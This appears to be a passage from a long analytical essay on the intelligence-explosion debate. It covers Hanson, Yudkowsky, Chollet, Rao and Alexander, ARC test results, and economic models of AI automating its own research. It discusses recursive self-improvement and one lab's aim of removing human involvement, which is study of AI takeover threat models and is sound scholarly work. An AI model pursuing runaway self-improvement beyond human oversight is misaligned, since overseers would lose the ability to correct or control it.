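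Yudkowsky pressed the point in chapter 38, "Underconstrained Abstractions", by asking whether chips would have improved at the same rate if the computers of 1970 could have run a researcher as good as a human. Hanson referred him to his own economic model. Yudkowsky complained that the model made machine workers cheaper but never faster than people, and that it took the improvement of computers as given. Hanson answered that the model's single quantity of labour already covered how fast each worker thinks. Yudkowsky had the better of this exchange, because a model that fixes the rate of chip progress in advance can't show whether faster researchers would change it. But faster thinking would not remove the bottleneck of making the chips.

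### Which kinds of reasoning to trust

Neither man had data on AIs that improve themselves, so they argued about what could stand in for it. In chapter 5, "The Weak Inside View", Yudkowsky sorted forecasting problems into three kinds:

- When people know exactly how each part behaves, as with the path of a moon rocket, they can calculate the result.
- When the problem resembles many earlier ones, such as whether a project will finish on time, they do better to look at how the earlier ones turned out.
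- When something has new causes, both methods fail, and the best available is a "weak inside view". The forecaster reasons about causes and draws only rough conclusions, such as that things should speed up.

Hanson rejected this scheme in chapter 8, "Abstraction, Not Analogy". He argued that every forecast, even one about a hammer, ignores some details and keeps others. Someone who wants to know whether the hammer will fit in a toolbox considers its size, and someone worried about lightning considers whether it conducts electricity. He thought an abstraction should be judged by whether it had proved useful for the purpose. Thousands of researchers had spent decades testing the abstractions he took from the economics of growth, whereas Yudkowsky had worked out his own. Hanson's rule, in chapter 36, was to test new ideas "near", where evidence is plentiful, before applying them "far".

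Hanson's rule that only tested abstractions count puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a new mechanism. In chapter 6, he said it was up to Yudkowsky to show why a sudden, solitary superpower was more likely than it seemed. Yudkowsky asked under chapter 36 which tested abstraction could have been used to predict the arrival of human intelligence. Hanson conceded that some observers might have lacked good enough evidence to predict it well. By his rule, then, an unprecedented event may look unlikely until it happens.

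Yudkowsky also denied that the economists' record supported as much as Hanson thought. In chapter 9 he argued that calling brains, farming, industry and AI all "singularities" nearly settles the argument in advance. In chapter 38 he discussed a growth theory in which new ideas come from combining old ones. A hundred ideas taken three at a time give 161,700 combinations, far more than anyone can explore. But the theory uses only the conclusion that ideas outnumber the people available to explore them. Data that fit this conclusion don't confirm the combination account, and many other accounts would fit equally well.

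Hanson could make the same complaint more forcefully. In chapter 12 he tried to derive a test from Yudkowsky's theory. If growth speeds up most when something changes the process doing the designing, then writing and science should have caused the great accelerations. But Hanson thought farming came from accumulated knowledge of plants and animals, and that few early farmers could write. Yudkowsky replied in chapter 13 that too many complications lay between his theory and the historical record for such a test. Hanson wrote that unless ideas connect to data, "I can't imagine how you could have much confidence in them." This is the weakest point in Yudkowsky's case, because history gives little support to a theory of what speeds up progress if the theory can't identify when progress sped up. Hanson's confidence in his own view was also limited. He gave a chance of between a quarter and a half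 that his series of transitions would not continue as before.

Yudkowsky's later report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, chapter 62 of the book, partly meets the demand. In it he proposed that each side write down its curves for the returns on cognitive reinvestment and state which ones past observations have ruled out.

### Explosion, fizzle or steady growth

Yudkowsky argued in chapter 33 that an AI that starts improving itself will either stall or improve explosively. One of his examples of stalling was a compiler, a program that turns code into a faster form, which can speed itself up once but not again. Another was Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat built in the 1980s, which improved some of its own rules and then stopped making progress. For an AI to neither stall nor improve explosively, returns would have to diminish at exactly the right rate, which he compared to flying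 through a narrow keyhole.

The keyhole is wider than Yudkowsky suggested, because under the growth equation $\dot A = kA^r$, every value of $r$ from 0 up to 1 gives growth that neither stops nor explodes. With $r = \tfrac12$, for example, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the tenth takes about 23 years, and the thousandfold gain takes about 75. But the same growth could also be fast. If the first doubling took a day, the thousandfold gain would take 75 days, so Yudkowsky needed an argument about timescale.

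He offered one in chapter 49, though he called it "a pretty naive version". A processor of the time performed about 2 billion steps a second. He guessed that any AI that explodes will need either fewer than $10^{15}$ sequential steps or more than $10^{19}$, because the number is unlikely to fall in the narrow range between them. The first figure comes to about six days and the second to about 160 years, so the explosion should take less than a week or more than a century. But the chance of falling between them depends on the full range of possibilities. Suppose the answer could lie anywhere from $10^{12}$ steps, or eight minutes, to $10^{22}$, or 160,000 years, with each power of ten equally likely. The middle range then has a 40 per cent chance. The argument also counts only computing steps, and leaves out the time needed to train models or build chip factories.

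Chapter 20, "Cascades, Cycles, Insight", retells a famous example of a threshold in a feedback loop. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago built a pile of graphite and uranium in which each splitting atom released neutrons that could split others. When each split caused on average 0.9994 more, the reaction died away. At 1.0006 it doubled every two minutes, and Fermi let it run for 28 minutes, which allowed 14 doublings, or about a 16,000-fold rise. The example is good evidence that a smooth process can have a sharp threshold. On method it favours Hanson, because Fermi had used a theory already tested on smaller piles to calculate that the pile would reach the threshold between its 56th and 57th layers. Nobody has measured the equivalent of the 1.0006 figure for AI.

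Machine tools are an older example of a self-improving loop. People used hand-made lathes and milling machines to make parts for better ones, and the machines soon worked more precisely than anyone could by hand. The spacing of atoms in the metal limits how precise they can become. A skilled person with a file can work to perhaps a hundredth of a millimetre, and the atoms in iron are about a quarter of a nanometre apart, so the limit was some 40,000 times finer than hand work.

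Other technologies have much less room to improve. Vinding notes that most engines and energy technologies already reach 15 to 40 per cent of their maximum possible efficiency, so even perfect ones would be only about 2.5 to 7 times more efficient. Both cases show that self-improving loops have bounds, but not where the bound lies for AI. Yudkowsky accepted in chapter 35 that there must be one, and his argument required only that it be far above the human level.

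Greater intelligence may bring diminishing returns in prediction. If small errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measuring today's weather ten times more accurately extends the forecast by less than a week. Planning in a complicated world may face the same limit, however clever the planner. But much of engineering avoids long-range prediction, as when a thermostat keeps a room warm without forecasting the weather.

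### How the expectations turned out

Hanson and Yudkowsky were arguing about hand-coded AI, and neither described the systems that followed. The builders of large language models instead wrote a fairly general learning program and trained it on an enormous amount of text.

Yudkowsky predicted the form of AI more accurately than Hanson did. He argued in chapter 37, "Permitted Possibilities and Locality", that humanlike skill in one demanding job would bring the ability to learn many others, much as an economy able to make toasters could surely make dishwashers. A single language model now writes software, translates and solves physics problems. By Yudkowsky's account, which he warned might be unfair, Hanson expected a large population of specialist AIs trading skills with one another. Hanson also guessed that brain emulations, which are software copies of scanned human brains, would arrive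 first, in two to six decades. Eighteen years later, language models do a wide range of professional work and nobody has emulated a human brain.

The two also disagreed about Cyc, Lenat's project to type common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Hanson defended it in chapter 31, "I Heart Cyc", and expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge if knowledge mattered as much as Lenat believed. Yudkowsky called nearly all of it "fake knowledge". He was right about Cyc, and the leading language models learned from ordinary text instead. But Hanson and Lenat were right that AI systems were slow learners partly because they knew so little, and the models' need for so much text is hard to reconcile with the hope that a clever design could do without it.

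On the race between projects, events have favoured Hanson. Several laboratories have stayed close together, and neither OpenAI nor Google led throughout ARIA's tests. Information also leaked between projects, as he had expected. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, and their competitors adopted it. Yudkowsky's case for a single winner, in chapter 37, relied on AI projects having designs too incompatible to share improvements. He said the argument would hold if this remained as true as it was in 2008, but designs have since become more compatible. Developers also download trained models and adapt them, which comes close to the trade in ready-made "cognitive content" that he thought unlikely.

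Spending on AI development fits neither Yudkowsky's forecast nor Hanson's neatly. In a comment under chapter 34, Yudkowsky suspected that someone could build a roughly human-level mind on a desktop computer from 2008, or even 1996. The leading developers have instead filled data centres with specialised chips. Their spending counts against the picture of a small team with a decisive insight, but it doesn't refute Yudkowsky, because he was describing what a much better theory of AI might allow. It supports Vinding's point about hardware and energy. It also counts somewhat against Hanson, who expected innovations to be spread across an economy, because only a few companies can afford the largest models.

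The foom has not happened, but this is only weak evidence for Hanson, because both men predicted uneventful years before an AI could do AI theory as well as human researchers. Yudkowsky expected the foom to begin in earnest at that point. Events so far most resemble a path that chapter 37 describes as possible but less likely, in which researchers improve an AI smoothly and it contributes little to its own improvement. Yudkowsky wrote that this would count against him to some degree.

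Yudkowsky also named an outcome that his analysis rules out. In it, researchers push an AI to the level of a very smart human and somewhat beyond, and it keeps improving smoothly without ever understanding its own workings or undergoing an intelligence explosion. Today's models outperform most experts at some tasks but fail at others that look easier, so it's hard to say whether they have reached the level at which his claim can be tested. That will become easier to judge as AI systems take on more AI research. If they overtake the best human researchers at designing AI and progress continues at an ordinary pace, Yudkowsky will have been wrong by his own standard.

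## Chollet and Yudkowsky on whether intelligence depends on body and surroundings

Hanson doubted that one AI project could suddenly leave all the others behind. The AI researcher François Chollet, who created the popular Keras toolkit for building AI models, made a more basic objection in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He argued that improving a brain can't make a mind arbitrarily capable, because the brain is only one part of a system that also includes a body, an environment and a culture. Yudkowsky's reply, which MIRI published the same year, quotes and answers the essay passage by passage.

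Chollet claimed that an intelligence explosion is impossible, so he needed an argument that rules out every way one could happen. Yudkowsky said he was only checking whether Chollet's arguments were valid. Even if he refuted all of them, he would not have shown that an explosion is likely.

### No free lunch

Chollet began with the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no problem-solving method beats random guessing across all possible problems. He concluded that general intelligence doesn't exist. In his view, an octopus is specialised in the problem of being an octopus, and a human in the problem of being human.

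Coin flips give a simple example of the theorem. Suppose someone sees two flips and has to guess the third, and all eight sequences of three flips are equally likely. Heads and tails are then equally likely on the third flip, whatever the first two were, so every guessing rule is right half the time, whether it looks for patterns or ignores the earlier flips.

Yudkowsky accepted the theorem but denied that it matters, because the real world is far more orderly than a random pick from all possible worlds. He illustrated this with Laplace's rule of succession, a method for predicting a coin of unknown bias. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, and the coin has landed heads $M$ times and tails $N$ times, the chance of heads on the next flip is

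$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}.$$

After four heads and no tails, the rule gives heads a chance of 5/6. It starts with no assumption about which way the coin is biased, but its estimates soon reflect the bias.

The theorem implies that a rule which does better on biased coins must do worse elsewhere, but the loss is small. If a coin lands heads 50 times in 100 flips, Laplace's rule gives the actual sequence about an eighth of the probability that a plain 50–50 rule gives it. If the coin lands heads 90 times, Laplace's rule gives the actual sequence about 700 trillion times the probability that the 50–50 rule does.

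Yudkowsky considers a mind more general if it does well in a wider range of orderly environments. A person can spot a repeating pattern of heads, tails, tails, which Laplace's rule can't detect. People can also walk on the Moon, where none of their ancestors lived, because the same physics holds there.

Yudkowsky was right about the theorem, and Chollet has since used the word "general" in much the same way as he does. In a 2026 interview with Fast Company Middle East, *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models*, Chollet says that a human "is generally intelligent" and can work out an unfamiliar game on the fly. This doesn't strictly contradict Chollet's essay, which denied that any mind is general across all possible problems, but nobody on the other side had claimed that such a mind exists.

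Generality doesn't remove the need for data, however. After 200 flips, an estimate of a coin's bias is typically off by about three percentage points, and no cleverer rule can do much better without additional information.

### Octopus bodies and feral children

Chollet asked what would happen if someone put a newly created human brain into an octopus at the bottom of the sea. He doubted it would survive more than a few days. He argued that human brains come with built-in expectations of hands that grab, a mouth that sucks and eyes in a moving head, and that they need these expectations to start controlling a body.

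Yudkowsky answered that such expectations might be a starting bias which experience can correct. He compared them to a Laplace predictor that starts as if it had already seen 72 heads and 26 tails, and so gives heads a 73 per cent probability. If the true rate is 7 per cent, he wrote, another thousand flips would correct the estimate. But the formula would then still give 13 per cent, and it would take about 6,500 flips to get below 8 per cent. Yudkowsky's example therefore slightly supports Chollet, because strong built-in expectations can take a lot of experience to unlearn.

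His better answer was that people needn't rely on instinct. A person at a console could learn to steer an octopus-like robot by deliberate effort, as people learn to drive cars and fly aeroplanes. They could even use Keras to train a program to steer it.

Chollet's next example was feral children, who grow up without human company. He said that they can no longer acquire language or human behaviour once they return to society, though he acknowledged that the evidence is scarce. Yudkowsky replied that human children have almost always grown up among people, so there was no selection pressure for a brain that develops without them. He concluded that the failure of feral children doesn't show how much of intelligence comes from culture. Nor does it show that an engineer couldn't supply the same thing in another way, since engineers also build wheels, which evolution never gave animals.

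This is a sound reply about what engineers could do. The example of the feral child also fits today's AI poorly, because a language model is nearly the opposite. It receives an enormous amount of human culture and has no body.

### Clever people and civilisation

Chollet argued that if the brain were what mattered most, people with exceptionally high IQs would solve problems that everyone thought unsolvable and take over the world, but they don't. Yudkowsky quoted the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's answer: "von Neumann? Newton? Einstein?"

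Yudkowsky also argued that people differ too little for the comparison to work. Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger than other people's, or 10,000 times faster, and he could not have had a complex mental faculty that others lack. If a faculty needs ten genes and half the population carries each one, only about one person in a thousand has all ten, which is too few for evolution to build the faculty.

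In a 2017 response to Chollet on the blog Windows On Theory, the computer scientist Boaz Barak agreed that intelligence alone rarely explains why someone changed history. He gave the example of William James Sidis, a child prodigy whose later life was rather sad. But he added that a large enough population of average minds, simulated at high speed, would accelerate scientific discovery. So one can doubt that a high IQ brings power and still expect AI to speed up science.

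The limited power of clever people is weak evidence about minds far outside the human range. But for the same reason, human history doesn't show that such minds would be powerful. Yudkowsky instead argued that they would be by pointing to how far humans have outstripped chimpanzees, a comparison Hanson had already disputed.

Chollet argued instead that invention comes from civilisation as a whole. In his view, no person could build an AI alone. It takes the work of billions of people over thousands of years, who stored much of their intelligence outside their brains, in books, mathematics and computers. Superhuman AIs would also be developed collectively "over centuries", and he thought that one of them could no more build an AI superior to itself than a single human could.

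Yudkowsky replied that this argument assumes a general rule that no single agent can get much further on a problem than civilisation has, and that the chess computer Deep Blue had already broken that rule. He also cited a game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best chess player, beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves online, guided by four chess masters. Yudkowsky thought this showed how inefficiently human brains work together.

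Both examples are less one-sided than he suggested. Kasparov had studied generations of recorded games, and a team at IBM built Deep Blue out of chips that no individual could have made. A single agent can beat civilisation at a task once civilisation has equipped it. This reply doesn't refute Chollet's account of where ability comes from, but his conclusion doesn't follow from that account, because a new AI would start with nearly everything people have digitised.

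### Bottlenecks and linear progress

According to Chollet, self-improving systems are already everywhere. Manufacturing robots make better manufacturing robots, empires use conquered land to conquer more, and money earns money. He argues that none of these has grown explosively, because another part of the system always becomes a bottleneck or others act against it. He considers science the closest existing thing to a self-improving AI, and he thinks its progress is linear. In his judgement, physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950. Each generation of scientists also needs longer training and works in a narrower field.

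Chollet also claimed that no complex real-world system follows the rule for exponential growth, $X(t+1) = aX(t)$ with $a > 1$. Yudkowsky answered that world economic output is an obvious counterexample. An economy that grows 3 per cent a year becomes about 19 times larger in a century, while one that keeps adding the same amount as in the first year only quadruples. World output has more than quadrupled over the past century. Yudkowsky acknowledged that bottlenecks exist but wrote that people work to get around them and often succeed.

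World output grows exponentially, which refutes the claim that self-improving systems can't, but growth of 3 per cent a year is not an explosion. On science, Yudkowsky broadly accepted that recent progress had been linear. He blamed "human bureaucracies shooting themselves in the foot", which he didn't expect to happen inside a single AI. He gave no evidence for that diagnosis, and the remaining problems may be harder, in which case an AI scientist would face them too. He had a better answer on training time, pointing out that every human has to learn from scratch, while software can copy what it knows.

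Barak disagreed with Chollet about whether science had been accelerating. He thought it had, because scientists use its results to make more progress. For example, quantum physics helps engineers build computers, and computer simulations then help physicists. There is no agreed unit of scientific progress, so he and Chollet may have been measuring different things.

Measured AI progress is now faster than a linear trend but short of an explosion. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic recently made two years' worth of progress on benchmarks in one year, mostly because of help from AI (Salvaggio 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). Anthropic commissioned the estimate, which METR said was substantially uncertain. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam calculates that the feedback loop of AI improving AI would have to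 be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

### From "some experience" to slow growth

Chollet's main argument in the essay was that a mind depends on particular senses, surroundings and upbringing, so improving only the brain is like trying to get more out of a factory by speeding up its conveyor belt. He concluded that mind, body and environment have to develop together, and that the process must therefore be slow.

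Yudkowsky agreed that any mind needs some experience to get from broad expectations to skill at a specific problem, but he saw no reason why this should take three decades rather than three days. He did not think it would matter if an AI needed three days to master an octopus's body. He allowed that other things would hold progress back even if thinking sped up, and guessed that AI researchers who thought a thousand times faster might make progress only 50 times faster.

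Yudkowsky's evidence for "three days" was AlphaGo Zero, which had reached superhuman play in that time. DeepMind had trained its predecessor, AlphaGo, on records of human games. AlphaGo Zero came less than two years later, had a simpler design and used none of those records. Yudkowsky saw no strong reason why an "AGI Zero" could not overtake human reasoning and science in a similar way.

But Chollet's argument was about how much experience a mind needs, not how much time. AlphaGo Zero played about 4.9 million games in those three days, or roughly 19 every second. A person who played ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play that many. The program is therefore a poor example of a mind that needs little experience. It needed a huge amount and got it quickly by playing against itself on a computer.

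Physical experience takes longer to collect. If each of those games had been an hour-long trial with a real machine, one machine would have needed about 560 years. A thousand machines could have done it in about seven months, if someone had built them and kept them working. But they couldn't have run all the trials at once, because a self-play system has to learn from earlier games before playing later ones. A better learner would need fewer trials, but AlphaGo Zero's results don't show how many fewer.

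Go also differs from the physical world in that its rules are short and completely known, the program can always tell who won, and nothing outside the board can affect the game. The writer Venkatesh Rao, in *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, calls it a closed world with no distinction between map and territory. A simulated game of Go is still a real game, unlike a simulated bridge, which can't carry traffic. Rao also objects to measuring general intelligence by how many moves ahead a program can calculate, joking that a printed bus timetable might then count as thinking a thousand moves ahead.

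AlphaGo Zero shows that software can surpass human performance without human examples. The same should be true in other fields where a computer can generate problems and check its own answers, including much of programming and mathematics. In November 2026 Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Their proof was in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Anthropic later used Claude to cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Mathematicians would still have to confirm that the statement the computer checked is the Riemann hypothesis. If it is, an AI without a body helped to solve one of the hardest known problems in mathematics.

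The lesson applies to the physical world only as far as simulators are accurate. A program can learn from a simulator only the physics it contains, explicitly or by implication, just as nobody could have recovered Newton's law of gravity from titotal's computer-generated apples. Engineers simulate circuits and aircraft very well, so an AI might make quick progress there. But someone still has to run experiments when nobody knows how a material behaves.

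### Rao on danger and Alexander on intelligence

Rao goes further than Chollet and denies that AI without a body could pose any special danger. He accepts that it can do ordinary harm, as when a trading program loses billions. But people who fear a superintelligence imagine a system with intentions of its own, and he thinks that idea makes sense only if there is something it is like to be that system. The phrase comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who used it to ask about a bat's experience.

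Rao says two features could help give a machine such a point of view, situatedness and embodiment. He defines situatedness as having a particular location and a boundary between itself and the rest of the world, and embodiment as being made of matter that the machine tries to protect or extend. He argues that systems trained on the internet have neither. An infant sees a world with consistent space and distance and gradually learns which part of it is "me", but the internet is a "junk-heap" of recorded sensations and text from which no such world emerges. He considers a superintelligent version of the language model GPT-3 as nonsensical as Douglas Adams's superintelligent shade of the colour blue.

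He doesn't think a body would create a special danger either. In a comment on Ribbonfarm, he wrote that handling a fully situated and embodied AI would be a normal engineering problem, at worst like "aligning" with sharks or the virus SARS-CoV-2. The virus is an awkward example for him because it killed millions of people and presumably has no subjective experience.

Readers on LessWrong made a related objection in the discussion thread *beyond hyperanthropomorphism*. One wrote that consciousness has very little to do with the fears people there usually describe. They worry about what a system might do. This seems right, since a chess program can beat a grandmaster without experiencing anything. Rao's claim that training on internet data could not support "super" agent-like behaviour of any sort is more useful because it is easier to test.

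The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander defended the concept of intelligence in Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023). He compares it with strength. It makes sense to call the boxer Mike Tyson stronger than Alexander's grandmother, even though strength is just a set of abilities that tend to go together. Mental abilities go together about as closely. Scores on the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT, an American university entrance test, correlate at 0.72, compared with 0.76 for the grip strength of a person's two hands. The correlation is loose enough to allow exceptions, such as the chess champion Garry Kasparov, whose IQ score of 135 is high but probably lower than the scores of some professors at a local university.

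Alexander then asks the reader to imagine steroids in a box with a very tight lid. Anyone strong enough to open the box can become stronger still, so a "strength explosion" is at least a coherent idea, and he thinks an intelligence explosion is coherent in the same way. He doesn't claim that this makes an intelligence explosion likely. One box gives only one boost, so a runaway increase would need a long row of boxes, each of which the person could open with the strength gained from the one before.

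His comparison answers the objection that "intelligence" is a meaningless word, but it doesn't guarantee that abilities found together in people will also be found together in machines. For several years, Chollet had a test on which machines did not show those abilities together.

### Language models and the ARC tests

Language models acquired a wide range of abilities without bodies, which surprised Brooks. This is strong evidence that a mind can be capable without a body of its own, but weaker evidence that bodies don't matter at all, because the people who wrote the training text had bodies and learned much of what they wrote by looking at things, handling them and experimenting. Chollet's claim that civilisation stores most human intelligence outside the brain has held up better than his octopus example, since language models are largely products of that store.

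Some prominent researchers still think something is missing. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, as saying that scaling up language models won't be enough to reach human-level AI, but it also notes that there is little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working. Developers are also now giving existing AI models bodies. In November 2026 PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 had sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96 per cent success rate.

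Chollet introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019 to measure how well a system handles problems it has never seen. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. Making models larger barely raised scores on the first version. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports that GPT-4.5 scored about 10 per cent and people above 95. The breakthrough came with models that adapt to each problem while they work on it, and a specialised version of OpenAI's o3 matched human performance. But in a passage from January 2025 that Willison reproduces on his weblog, Chollet called the first version the simplest possible test of the ability to adapt, so passing it shows much less than failing it does.

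The third version, ARC-AGI-3, is the most relevant to the dispute about experience. It puts an AI into a simple video game without instructions, so the AI has to press buttons, see what happens, and work out the rules and the goal. Chollet compares this to a small child learning how a room responds to what they do.

| Test | Date | System | Conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | OpenAI o3 | Adapts while solving | 1–2% |
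| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | Competition winner | Private puzzles | 24.03% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2026 | Fields Model, competition winner | Private puzzles | 91.25% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Spring 2026 | Best models at launch | – | Below 1% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Provider Adapter | 100% |
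| ARC-AGI-3 | December 2026 | Tufa Labs, competition winner | Competition rules | 72.56% |

Faisal (2026) reports the competition results in *ARC Prize 2026* and adds that all the winning programs can run offline. A harness is the software around a model that passes it information and handles its memory. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that its Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. That run cost $26,000. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, the Provider Adapter is a proprietary layer that rival developers can't use.

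The same model scored 37 points higher with different software around it. Lower reasoning effort probably doesn't explain the gap, because EconoTimes (2026) reports that the model was at its maximum effort in the lower-scoring run. Chollet wrote in 2017 that "we are our tools", and a gap this large suggests that something similar is true of AI systems. But the tools in this case were software, which developers can improve much faster than a body or a laboratory.

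The number of actions matters as much as the score, because it measures how much experience the model needed inside each game. Live Science reports that in ARC Prize's testing, Astra used on average 51.7 per cent fewer actions per level than human players. That supports Yudkowsky's point that needing some experience doesn't mean needing a lot of it. It also counts against Rao, because handling an unfamiliar environment is a large part of what he thought internet training could not provide. But the figure leaves out any practice the model had beforehand. Chollet's standard was that an AI should solve the games without first training on millions of others, and outsiders can't readily check that when a model's training data is secret.

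Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports that, when the test came out, Chollet said any rapid improvement would be real progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-like general ability. He also told Fast Company Middle East that even a near-perfect score would not mean human-level intelligence. The games take minutes to learn, while a person learns for decades, and their worlds are much simpler than the real one. Chollet said both things before the scores rose, so he can't fairly be accused of inventing an excuse afterwards.

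His caution is similar to the objection to AlphaGo Zero. ARC-AGI-3 is harder than Go in one important way, because its rules aren't given, but it's still software that responds the same way every time and never wears out or breaks. Real use is harder, and TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that users found faults in GPT-6.2 Astra despite its perfect score.

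### Chollet's position in 2026

Chollet now expects AGI fairly soon. According to an automated summary, Summify's *François Chollet*, he said in a March 2026 podcast interview, Lightcone's *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI*, that AGI could arrive as early as 2030, around the time of the sixth or seventh ARC test. In 2017 he wrote that superhuman AI would take centuries. AGI need not be superhuman, but he clearly expects faster progress now than he did then.

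Chollet still thinks that scaling up today's models is inefficient. His laboratory, Ndea, is trying to build systems that explain data with the shortest possible program, and he puts its chance of success at around 10 to 15 per cent. According to Summify, the laboratory's priorities also include recursive self-improvement, with the aim of removing human involvement.

That aim is compatible with the 2017 essay, where Chollet argued that self-improving systems are common but still grow slowly. The summary doesn't mention an intelligence explosion, so it is no evidence that he has changed his mind about one. But he now believes that AGI might need fewer than 10,000 lines of code, working on a large store of knowledge, and he hopes to build systems that learn from much less data than today's. If he is right, the need for experience would limit AI less than he argued in 2017, and his case against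 an explosion would depend more on bottlenecks outside the program, such as computer hardware and physical experiments.

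## AI that improves AI without a body

Most AI research happens on computers. A researcher reads papers, writes code, starts a training run and studies the results, and none of this requires a body or a childhood among other people. If AI systems learned to do this work, they might improve one another without facing the obstacles that Chollet and the roboticists describe.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, think AI companies may automate their own research before most other work. The work is mainly digital, many of its results are easy to score, and the companies have better records of it than of anyone else's. (The authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and also senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic, who have both inside knowledge and a commercial interest.)

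AI that improves AI without a body is appealing in large part because it can run tests quickly. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) simulated an agent that makes progress by testing one hypothesis after another. Each test took one unit of time in the digital world and 100 in the physical world. An agent that always picked the best hypothesis available finished in 9.4 units in the digital world and 902 in the physical one.

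In this model, intelligence is only the skill of choosing which hypotheses to test. Suppose one hypothesis in ten is good. An agent that chooses well 90 per cent of the time, and at random otherwise, picks a good one on 91 per cent of its tries. An agent that chooses well only 10 per cent of the time does so on 19 per cent, so the cleverer agent is nearly five times as fast. Even if good hypotheses were extremely rare, it would be at most nine times as fast. But Luuk assumes that a cleverer agent can't invent a quicker test or use reasoning to avoid one, which people who expect an intelligence explosion would deny.

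Critics reply that software research is physical too, because experiments run on chips that need electricity, and training takes time. Anthropic seems to agree about the chips. According to The Decoder, in the company's most extreme scenario AI systems fully improve themselves, and the pace depends only on the available computing power.

### Amdahl's law and Yudkowsky's two guesses

Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, gives the speed-up of a whole job when only part of it gets faster. If a fraction $p$ of the work becomes $s$ times faster, then

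$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}.$$

If nine tenths of the work takes no time, the remaining tenth still takes as long as before, so the whole job gets ten times faster. If that nine tenths gets only ten times faster, the whole job gets about 5.3 times faster.

Anthropic has encountered the law in its own work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as the company's model Claude produced more code, human review became the bottleneck. Thorstad includes bottlenecks of this kind among his reasons for doubting the singularity.

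The formula also applies to Yudkowsky's guess, in his MIRI reply to Chollet, that researchers who thought a thousand times faster might make progress only 50 times faster if they had computers but could do no new physics or biology experiments. He also guessed that giving today's researchers computers a thousand times as fast would speed up progress at most fivefold.

By Amdahl's law, a 50-fold gain means that thinking makes up 98 per cent of the work, and a fivefold gain from faster computers means that computing makes up 80 per cent. These shares can't both be right, because they add up to more than 100 per cent. Yudkowsky's words "at most" would also allow a computing share of 2 per cent, but then computers a thousand times faster would speed up research by only 2 per cent, which is implausible given how long researchers wait for training runs.

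A more sensible reading is that the shares can change. Yudkowsky wrote that the fast researchers would mostly run less ambitious experiments, because they would need results sooner and have to use less computing power. He assumed that thought can partly replace computing power.

### How far thinking can replace computing

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, to measure how easily compute and research staff can replace each other. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, a company that wants the same research at the lowest cost will raise its ratio of compute to staff by $\sigma$ per cent. When $\sigma$ is zero, the two work only in a fixed ratio, like left and right shoes.

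The usual formula for research output $F$ from compute $K$ and labour $L$ is

$$F=\left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}+(1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}},$$

where $\gamma$ is the weight on compute. (At $\sigma=1$ it becomes $K^{\gamma}L^{1-\gamma}$.) The table holds compute fixed, gives the two inputs equal weight, and shows how many times output rises as labour increases.

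| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 17 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | no limit |

The top row matches Amdahl's law with half the work sped up, because the two formulas are the same at an elasticity of 0.5.

A thousandfold increase in research labour is plausible. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about $10^{13}$ tokens (short pieces of text) a day. A model uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a human researcher a working day, so the daily output would match the work of 20 million researchers. The leading AI companies employ thousands. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error either way, and they assume that an AI as good as an expert would need no more computing power to run than today's models.

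Equal weights may overstate labour's contribution. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training a model. With a weight of one third on labour, 100 times the labour would multiply output by about 1.5 if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, by 4.6 if it is 1, and by 16 if it is 2.

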